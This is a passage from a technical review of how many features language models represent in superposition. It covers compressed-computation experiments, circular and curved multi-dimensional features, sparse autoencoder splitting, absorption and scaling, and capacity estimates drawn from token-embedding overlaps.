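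When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M was strongest. A solution built only from M had a similar pattern of losses, but it didn't match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the results come from single training runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which made M zero from the start. When trained on the usual squared error, the network again computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 approximately. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. An error of 1 on half of the outputs and an error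 of 0.71 on all of them give the same average squared error, but the second gives half the average fourth-power error.

In the new solution, each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To test this code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation pattern of one input to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output became the one for the second input. The solution that ignores half the inputs had 28 times the loss of the trained network. These results are good evidence that the network computed in superposition, though its outputs averaged only about 81% of the correct values.

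Two studies trained networks to compute ANDs, the task analyzed in the theory. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits for computing the AND of every pair, unlike the sparse random connections of Hänni and colleagues. Adler and Shavit cite a 2025 follow-up by their own group, in which small networks trained by gradient descent learned to give each AND its own set of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's construction.

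Training can therefore find such solutions in small networks, but the result depends on the task and the loss. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy on the next token, a loss that none of the compressed-computation experiments used. The network trained with fourth-power loss also has only one layer and no correction step, so its results don't show whether training can control errors across the layers of a deep network.

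## The view that features cannot be counted as single directions

The fifth view is that a model has no fixed list of features with one direction each. Some properties need several dimensions, some quantities vary along a curve, and sparse autoencoders give different lists of features depending on their size and training. Every formula so far contains N, the number of features, as if a fixed list existed. On this view, the number of features that fit in d dimensions depends on what one decides to count as a feature.

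### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to an input. By this definition alone, any two features could be counted as a single two-dimensional feature. They therefore called a feature reducible if some rotation of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places in a text are two features if they are independent.

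A position on a circle is irreducible because its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, depend on each other and are nearly always active together. Knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both are nonzero at almost every point. Rotating the axes doesn't change this.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features in GPT-2 small by grouping the roughly 25,000 latents of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters, each containing latents with similar directions. They then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and examined the shapes. Among about 500 clusters, they found three clear circles, which held the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. In Mistral 7B, they found only the days and the months among about 2,000 clusters. They did not know whether multi-dimensional features are rare or their method misses most of them.

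The circles also affect what models do. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one for the other day.

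Features with several dimensions take up more room, but the number that fit still grows exponentially with width. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of q-dimensional features that fit with overlaps of at most ε is at least

(1/q) exp(Cdε²/q²),

where C is a constant and the overlap is the largest one between any direction in one feature's subspace and any direction in another's. For planes, the exponent is a quarter of its value for single directions. Most of that loss comes from the proof, which assembles each plane from directions chosen separately. For planes chosen at random, the union bound with a normal approximation gives about 300 million planes in 8,192 dimensions at ε = 0.1, compared with 800 million single directions.

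The number of features in the weekday plane is harder to determine. The plane could contain one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, with directions that point to the corners of a heptagon. In the second case, the directions for neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, which does little harm if a token never names two days at once.

The choice depends partly on whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as they would if the angle varied continuously with time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60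 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 passages from the web. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle, which supports counting seven features. They cite a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for its calculations. But days of the week are themselves discrete, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

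### A character count on a curve

The number of characters in a line of text has many more possible values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, decides where to break lines. They removed the line breaks from prose and added new ones at fixed widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. It receives text as tokens, not individual characters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how many fit on a line, and whether the next word is too long for the remaining space.

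Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie along a twisting curve. The curve is one-dimensional because the character count alone determines a position on it. A linear readout of the residual stream after layer 1 still explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, a result that on its own might suggest that the count increases along a single direction.

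Two experiments showed that the model uses this subspace. Deleting it from an early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

A curve through six dimensions keeps the vectors for different counts at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts reasonably well. On a straight line with evenly spaced counts, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalisation would remove most of that difference. Using 150 perpendicular directions would separate the counts perfectly but take up 150 dimensions.

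A curve also lets the model compare two quantities with a dot product. The product of two single numbers just grows as either of them grows. For two angles a and b on a circle, the dot product is

cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b),

which is largest when the angles are equal. If one circle is first rotated by a fixed angle, the dot product is largest at a fixed difference instead. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar with the curves for character count and line width, so that these heads respond when a line is nearly full.

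They had first noticed the character count through a dictionary of 10 million latents. Ten of these respond to the count, each over its own range. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and their weighted sum follows the curve closely. The model's representation of the count can therefore be correctly described as one quantity, six dimensions, ten latents or 150 values.

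### Why one curve produces many latents

Sparse autoencoders learn many latents for one curve because they are trained to use few latents for each activation. Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. An autoencoder with two latents had to use both for every point. With ten latents, their directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active for each point. No position on the circle is special, so where the directions end up is arbitrary.

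Suppose that only one latent can be active at a time and that M latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Every point on the circle is within an angle of π/M of the nearest latent, so the largest error is sin(π/M). This is 0.31 for ten latents and 0.03 for 100. A larger dictionary could therefore reduce the error by adding latents to the same circle, without finding anything new in the model.

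For the character count, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, a division they call "in some sense canonical". They did find some duplication, with three latents active at about 20 to 45 characters. One responds on lines of any width, another mainly on long lines and the third mainly near the end of a line.

The number of latents used for a direction can also depend on the autoencoder's training objective. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues in which a dictionary trained to rebuild activations used 593 latents for a single direction, while one trained end to end to preserve the model's output used two. The direction accounted for more variance than any other at that point in the model, but altering it at positions after the first token of a text had no real effect on the output.

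### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. For example, a latent for mathematics may be replaced by latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a simpler property, the first letter of a word, in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, "starts with L" was split between a latent for lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". These count as one feature or two depending on whether upper and lower case are treated as different.

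Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the two most useful, and so on. They score each classifier with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and counts an additional latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. A different threshold would give a different count of split features for the same dictionary.

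Absorption is harder to notice. One of the Gemma latents responds to words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it stays at zero on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction by only 0.12, about a fifth as much as the main latent's does. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the rebuilt activation. After Chanin and colleagues removed that part of the "short" latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer significantly affected the model's prediction of the first letter.

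This happens because "short" always starts with S. If each feature had its own latent with strength 1, a penalty on the sum of the strengths would be 2. If the two features' directions are perpendicular, a single latent pointing along their sum can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that also represents "starts with S", and an "S" latent that does not activate on "short".

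Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, one latent responded to the general feature only when the specific one was absent, and another combined the two. The autoencoder had the right number of latents, but two of them no longer matched the features.

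Larger dictionaries do not solve the problem. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in six of seven types of autoencoder, although all seven reconstructed the activations more accurately.

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Each had about 131,000 latents, and they started from different random values. If each run had drawn its latents at random from one fixed list, that overlap would imply a list of about 437,000. But common features are more likely to turn up in both runs, which biases the estimate downward, while arbitrary divisions of curves and combinations of features bias it upward.

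Korznikov and colleagues ran an experiment, also described by Shi and colleagues, that suggests how such disagreement can arise. They generated activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents on them. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but their latents came close to only three of the directions. Another type recovered 99.9% of the directions. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions, and different runs may learn different wrong ones.

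### Capacity measured in bits

Information theory offers a measure that doesn't require a list of features. Suppose that each of the d coordinates lies between −R and R, and that a reader can tell two values apart only if they differ by at least s. Shi and colleagues give the limit

number of distinguishable activations ≤ (1 + 2R/s)^d.

The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this number, which is proportional to d. With unlimited precision, s could be arbitrarily small, and a single coordinate could distinguish any number of messages. Width therefore limits information only if precision is also limited. At 16 bits per coordinate, a width of 8,192 gives the limit of 131,072 bits mentioned earlier.

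Sparse features need only a small part of this capacity. Identifying 100 active features out of a million takes 1,470 bits, or 0.18 bits per dimension. Identifying 100 out of a billion takes about 2,465 bits, or 0.30 bits per dimension. By bit count alone, the stream could identify about 18,000 active features out of a million. The guarantees in the third view allowed only 53 for a dot product and 198 for sparse optimisation in the typical case.

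The gap is so large because a count of bits assumes an ideal code and a decoder with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone numbered every possible set of 100 features and wrote the number of the active set in binary. That number would fit into 92 coordinates of 16 bits each, but no coordinate would correspond to a particular feature. A layer would have to decode the whole number to determine whether a text is in French, and one wrong digit could change the entire set. A neuron that takes a dot product and applies a ReLU can't decode such a number.

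Models may also use much less precision than is available. In the line-breaking study, classifiers that estimated the character count from the residual stream were typically off by about 5 characters. If all 150 counts are equally common, the exact count provides 7.2 bits of information, and an estimate with that error provides roughly 3.

The amount of stored information also does not show how much of it affects a given task. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that split concept representations into a part to which the model's output was especially sensitive and a remainder. The sensitive part made up about 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The experiment used an unreleased model, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

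### The case for counting anyway

Researchers who still count directions can reply that the directions are useful even if the list is not unique. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without a dictionary and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the curve by using the latents, and they regard the two as descriptions of the same thing. The curve is the simpler description, but researchers have to know what quantity to look for before they can fit a curve.

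The weekday circle provides similar evidence. Engels and colleagues found its plane in Mistral 7B by clustering latents from layer 8, and compared it with a plane fitted directly to examples of the seven days. When they used the latents' plane to change the day, the model's score for the original answer was 2.01 below its score for the new one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they applied both planes at layer 6, the latents' plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

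Successful steering is still weak evidence that a direction is one of the model's own features. The nearly random autoencoders from the first section scored 0.73 on one editing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. On a stricter test that allowed changes to only a few latents, random directions performed much worse than trained ones.

The other reply is that a count can be meaningful if its resolution is stated. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that one reader of a given type can recover to a given accuracy, divided by the width. In their example of two rare features that share one dimension, the packing degree is 2 for a suitable nonlinear reader and 0 for a linear reader that must explain more than half of each feature's variance. Both values are exact, and they differ because they measure what different readers can recover.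 Similarly, one can count how many 20-character ranges a reader can distinguish on the line-breaking curve, even though the curve has no natural number of parts.

This answers the objection in principle, but calculating the packing degree requires a list of candidate features and their true strengths. Researchers know both in toy models but have to estimate them for a language model. Until they can estimate them better, a count of latents describes a particular dictionary, and comparing two counts requires knowing at least the size, sparsity and training objective of both dictionaries.

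## How many features have been found in real models

Researchers have trained dictionaries with as many as 34 million latents on a single layer of a language model. They have also tried to use such dictionaries to estimate a model's total number of features, but every estimate depends on unconfirmed assumptions.

### The large dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries on it, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance.

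Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live latents.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. To reduce the number of dead latents, they started each latent with the same vector for reading and writing, and added a training objective that made dead latents reconstruct part of the remaining error. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these measures. This left about 15 million live latents, more than in the largest Claude dictionary, which was twice the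 size.

The test for dead latents can also count a rare latent as dead. If a concept turns up once in 12 million tokens on average, it has a 43% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million. But the low share of dead latents for GPT-4 suggests that most of those for Claude resulted from the training method.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025; Google DeepMind, 2025) is the most extensive public collection of dictionaries and covers every layer of Google's five Gemma 3 models. Most layers have dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have one of about 1 million for the residual stream. Public dictionaries for the Llama models with a width of 8,192 are much smaller. The company Goodfire released one with about 65,000 latents for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

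Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 latents per dimension, a common choice in research, for two smaller models. The table omits figures that the developers have not published or have given only in charts.

| Model | Width d | Layer | Latents | Dead | Average active | Variance explained | Latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
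| Claude 3 Sonnet | | middle | 1,048,576 | 2% | under 300 | at least 65% | |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | | middle | 4,194,304 | 35% | under 300 | at least 65% | |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | | middle | 33,554,432 | 65% | under 300 | at least 65% | |
| GPT-4 | | five sixths through | 16 million | 7% | | | |
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | four layers | about 1 million | | 10 to 150 (target) | | about 1,640 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | four layers | about 1 million | | 10 to 150 (target) | | about 195 |
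| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 50 | about 65,000 | | | | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 12 | 73,728 | 0.1% | 160 | 85% | 32 |

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates the ratio of latents to dimensions for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the model had the width of GPT-3, about 12,000, its largest dictionary would have roughly 2,800 latents per dimension. The post considers a width of about 8,200 more likely, which would give about 4,100. Counting only live latents reduces these figures to roughly 1,000 and 1,400.

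These ratios are weak evidence about the models themselves. McDougall and colleagues used the same dictionary sizes for all five Gemma models, so the smallest model has the highest ratio. They also set a target for the number of active latents in Gemma Scope 2 before training, while in the Claude dictionaries that number depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

### Evidence that some latents match concepts

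There is good evidence that some individual latents match a concept. One latent in the smallest Claude dictionary is active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It is not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it is active on division by zero and invalid inputs. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its maximum activation on code without a bug, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced.

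Most latents are also not just copies of neurons. In a random sample from that dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

Some latents in larger dictionaries add detail to what smaller ones already contain, and others cover new concepts. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to 11 narrower ones in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes, while the smallest has nothing similar among the nearest latents.

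These examples show that the dictionaries contain some real features, but not what share of their features are real. Templeton and colleagues picked several of the examples because they were easy to interpret.

### Estimating a total from rare concepts

The first way to estimate the total number of features starts from concepts that the model can write about but the dictionary lacks. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them. In their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, and they concluded that the model has many more features than they had found.

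They gave the model a phrase containing the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any of them identified the concept specifically. The dictionary could still represent a borough that failed this test, for example through a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would identify New York City. The missing boroughs are therefore evidence of missing features only if the model represents each borough with its own direction.

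"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports a more systematic test with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. The chance that a concept had a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. When frequency was multiplied by the number of live latents, the curve relating it to the chance of having a latent was nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

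By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. At a width of 8,192, that dictionary would have 16 trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as Kimi K3.

The rule predicts the dictionary size needed to find a given concept. Estimating the total number of features also requires knowing how rare a concept can be before the model stops representing it, which the experiment can't determine. The dictionaries were trained on text similar to the model's own training data, so a rare concept may lack a latent because the model never learned it or because the dictionary saw too few examples. The model's answers show that it learned the boroughs' names, but nobody has checked whether it learned most other rare concepts.

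### A ceiling from the training data

The amount of training text offers a rough upper limit. Suppose that a model trains on T tokens, that k features are active on an average token, and that it needs at least r examples to learn a feature. The text contains kT activations in total, so

N ≤ kT / r.

With 10 trillion tokens, 100 active features per token and 1,000 examples per feature, the limit is a trillion features. The earlier figure of 10 trillion, one feature for each token of training text, assumes k = 1 and r = 1. That figure isn't a strict ceiling, because one token can be an example of many features.

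The limit is lower if some features are more frequent than others. Under Zipf's law, a pattern common in language, the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. If features follow this law, then with the same three numbers, about 40 billion features meet the thousand-example requirement, because common features account for most of the activations.

Nobody has measured r, and it probably varies between features. Combinations such as "Christmas in July" may need no examples of their own. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the weights probably limit the number of features more than the text does, because 40 billion features would leave fewer than two parameters for each.

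### Estimating a total from reconstruction error

If larger dictionaries keep rebuilding activations more accurately, they may be finding more features, and the trend might show where the list ends. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries, with the number of latents M and the number active k as inputs. For k = 128 it reduces to

unexplained share of variance ≈ 2.14 × M^(−0.22) + 0.18.

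The first term is a power law that falls by about 40% when the number of latents, M, grows tenfold. The second term doesn't depend on M, so the formula never gives a value below 18%.

| Latents M | Unexplained variance at k = 128 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 20% |
| no limit (extrapolated) | 18% |

A power law has no endpoint, so the formula doesn't give an estimate of N. If the model had exactly 50 million features and each needed one latent, the error should stop falling near 50 million latents. The largest dictionary may be too small to reach that point.

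A falling error isn't proof of new features either. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could have a latent for every possible direction. It could then rebuild every activation with a single latent while revealing nothing about the model.

The same effect occurs to a lesser degree in dictionaries of realistic size. Suppose that activations have no structure at all and point in random directions, and that the latents are random too. The nearest of M latents overlaps an activation by about √(2 ln M / d), so removing the activation's component along that latent reduces its squared length by a share of about 2 ln M / d. If one divides the dictionary into k groups and takes the best latent from each group in turn, the remaining error is roughly

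unexplained share of variance ≈ (M/k)^(−2k/d).

This is also a power law in M, although there are no features to find. At a width of 8,192 with 128 active latents, its exponent is only about 0.03. Structureless activations could produce the GPT-4 exponent of 0.22 only at a width below about 1,200, which is hardly plausible for a successor to GPT-3. The dictionaries must therefore be using some structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error at fixed k. One reason, according to the formula, is that wider vectors are harder to rebuild from the same number of latents, even if the model has no additional features.

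Some features may be manifolds, meaning that they vary over a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud et al., 2025) adapts a model of how training divides limited capacity. In the adapted model, each latent added to a sparse autoencoder either covers a new feature or improves the approximation of a manifold that already has latents, depending on which reduces the average error more.

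Suppose that the i-th most important feature contributes error in proportion to i^(−(1+a)) before it has any latents, and that n latents reduce a manifold's error in proportion to n^(−b). Balancing the benefit of the last latent on each manifold gives two cases. If b is larger than a, the number of features covered is proportional to M. If b is smaller, it grows only as

M^((1+b)/(1+a)).

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, ten times as many latents would cover only 4.2 times as many features. Even in the first case, the dictionary can need several latents per feature. If importance follows Zipf's law (a = 0) and b is again 0.25, it needs about five on average. The 12 million live latents in Claude would then represent about 2.4 million features.

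Michaud and colleagues left open which case applies to real dictionaries. The answer depends on the shapes of the manifolds and how their importance is distributed, and researchers don't know either of these for a large model.

### What the dictionaries leave unexplained

The share of variance a dictionary leaves unexplained is a poor measure of how many features it has missed. If 100 features of similar strength are active on each token, a feature that appears once in 10 million tokens contributes about a billionth of the total variance. An unexplained share of 20% could therefore contain 200 million such features, or none if the error comes from somewhere else.

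Some of the error comes from the autoencoder itself. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used makes active latents weaker than they should be, a problem they call shrinkage. If all active latents were 20% too weak, the dictionary would leave 4% of the variance unexplained even with perfect directions. Gao and colleagues avoided this penalty by keeping a fixed number of latents, but their formula for the error still includes a term that adding latents doesn't remove. They suggest that activations may contain noise, or a kind of structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture.

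In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied the variance that dictionaries leave unexplained, which they call "dark matter". They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. The other half contained fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, and dictionaries trained on it performed worse. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

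Part of the linearly predictable error may come from missing features, because their directions are still present in the original activation. The rest of the error is less likely to reveal new features. This split weakens the argument that every unexplained percentage point corresponds to a certain number of missing features, but it doesn't show how many are missing.

The missing variance affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with those rebuilt from the 16 million latents, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. By another common measure, the dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss, but the baseline for that measure is setting the whole residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well.

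McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much dictionaries miss, and how much it matters, among the open problems that their collection might help solve.

### Dictionaries with random directions

A count of latents supports a lower bound on N only if researchers can tell which latents correspond to features. Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual methods for identifying them by training autoencoders with one part held at or near random values.

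In the first version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, and training changed only which inputs activated each latent and how strongly. In the second, the vectors that determine which inputs activate a latent stayed random, while training adjusted the thresholds and the dictionary directions. The third let the directions change, but each had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

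The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. The first row is for one type of autoencoder with 160 active latents, and the other two rows are for another type. The probing test measures how accurately the best single latent identifies a topic or language, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

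| Test | Fully trained | Directions fixed | Activation vectors fixed | Directions kept near start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Probing, 225 active | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | |
| Editing, 160 or more active | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 (at 160) | up to 0.78 |

Automated descriptions were also nearly as accurate for the third version (0.88) as for the fully trained dictionary (0.90). To calculate these scores, one language model described each latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Even with fixed activation vectors, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

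These results are a serious problem for anyone who counts a latent as a feature because it has a convincing description. They are weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain no real features. The third version can learn a great deal, because an overlap of 0.8 with its starting position allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach an overlap of 0.6 with that feature, about 29 times the typical overlap of random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The first two versions each have one trained part, so neither is a completely random dictionary.

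The fixed directions show that a high explained variance proves little by itself. If activations had no structure, the best latents from a random dictionary of the same size would still explain about 47% of the variance, not far below the 58% that Korznikov and colleagues measured. With 34 million random latents, 300 of them active at once, and a width of 8,192, the figure would be about 51%. The explained variance of at least 65% in Claude is higher, but much of it could come from the dictionary's size alone. The rise from 58% to 85% in Gemma is stronger evidence that training finds structure.

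Their synthetic tests suggest that a count of latents could be far from a count of features. The earlier experiment, with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, gave every feature the same frequency. A second version gave the features very different frequencies, with 20 still active on average. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

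In this test, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct most of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature.

Real dictionaries might do better or worse. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlated features to make the task harder, but their synthetic data is very crowded. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing condition used for the third view requires a width of 232, more than twice the width they used. For 100 active features out of a million, it requires fewer than 2,000 dimensions, well within the width of a large model.

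### Which lower bounds the evidence supports

The features in Gemma 3 27B would outnumber its dimensions if just over 0.5% of the latents in its largest dictionary corresponded to distinct features. For the largest Claude dictionary, about 0.1% of the live latents would be enough if the model were as wide as GPT-3. The dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is much weaker evidence, because more than 12.5% of its latents would have to correspond to distinct features. If only 9% did, as in the poorer synthetic results, the dictionary would contain about 5,900 features, fewer than the model's 8,192 dimensions.

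The frequency tests on Claude provide some independent support. In the four tested categories, the largest dictionary has a latent for most concepts that occur more than once in 12 million tokens. English has tens of thousands of words and names at least that common. If most of them also have latents, the dictionary probably has more concept-specific latents than the model has dimensions, even without counting latents that lack a clear meaning. This estimate extrapolates from a few hundred tested concepts and assumes that a latent that matches a word also matches a feature of the model.

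Token identity gives a lower bound on the number of features without relying on a dictionary. Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary has about 30 tokens for each dimension of its stream. If the first layers can distinguish nearly all of them, the stream there represents far more possible tokens than it has dimensions. This is the easiest case for superposition because only one token is present at a time. It doesn't show that the middle layers hold as many concepts.

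Together, these results make it very likely that N is larger than d in at least some large models. N could plausibly be in the millions for the largest models, but that depends on what share of the latents are real features. Nobody has measured that share, so neither 12 million for Claude nor 15 million for GPT-4 is a proven minimum.

The dictionaries don't provide a maximum either. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total and thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They expected finding all the features in every layer with current methods to take much more compute than training the model. Adding up the latents from separate layers wouldn't give an accurate total, because it would count many features more than once. When McDougall and colleagues tried combining dictionaries from different layers, they found latents for nearly identical concepts and had to develop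 a method for removing the duplicates.

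## How much overlap trained models tolerate and how much of the width they use

Researchers can also estimate how many features a model has from the geometry of trained models, since a count of latents cannot settle the number. If they knew how much overlap a model allows between unrelated directions, they could calculate how many directions fit into its width, but a small error in measuring the overlap would change the answer greatly.

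### Overlaps between token embeddings

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured overlaps in the embedding matrix, which is available for every open model and doesn't change with the input. Guha calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of token embeddings in each of 45 models. In most models, the values cluster around zero, with a longer tail on the positive side. The tail comes mainly from variants of one word, such as "cat" and "Cat", but also from related words, such as "cat" and "dog".

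Guha wanted to know where the unrelated pairs end and this tail begins, and placed the boundary at

ε = μ + 2σ,

the mean of the similarities plus two standard deviations. This ε is meant to be the overlap that a model accepts between unrelated directions. Guha argues that it may also apply to features, because they share the stream with the embeddings and later layers read both with dot products, but calls this a hypothesis.

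The models fall into two classes, 31 with ε below 0.1 and 14 with ε above 0.2. The second class is mostly narrower models that use the same matrix for the embeddings and for scoring the next token. Guha concludes that the embeddings in this class are not close to perpendicular and does not estimate their capacity.

However, a high ε may have a simpler cause. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix changes all the tokens' scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. When the same matrix is used for input embeddings and output scores, the output therefore creates no training pressure to remove a component that all the rows share. If that component made up a quarter of each embedding's squared length, the average similarity would be 0.25 even if the remaining parts were almost perpendicular. Subtracting the average embedding before measuring would show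 whether a shared component caused the high ε.

### From an overlap to a number of directions

To convert ε into a number of directions, Guha first generated random sets of vectors and recorded the largest overlap in each, keeping the best of 1,000 attempts. The results fit the formula

N = exp(dε²/3.029).

For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645, this gives 277 directions. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concluded that training packs directions far better than chance.

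Guha then optimised the vectors directly. An optimiser adjusted each set for 5,000 steps to reduce a high power of the overlaps, between the 40th and the 60th, so that the largest ones dominated. With widths of 32 to 4,096 and between 2,000 and 32,000 vectors, the results fit

N = d × exp(dε²/1.293).

A version with four fitted constants matches the data slightly better, and Guha used it for the published estimates:

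N = (d × exp((d^0.972 × ε²/0.458)^0.691))^0.937.

It gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. At a width of 8,192 it gives 2.4 × 10⁸ for ε = 0.05 and 2.0 × 10¹⁴ for ε = 0.09. The table shows some of the results for individual models, along with μ + 2σ for random directions at the same width.

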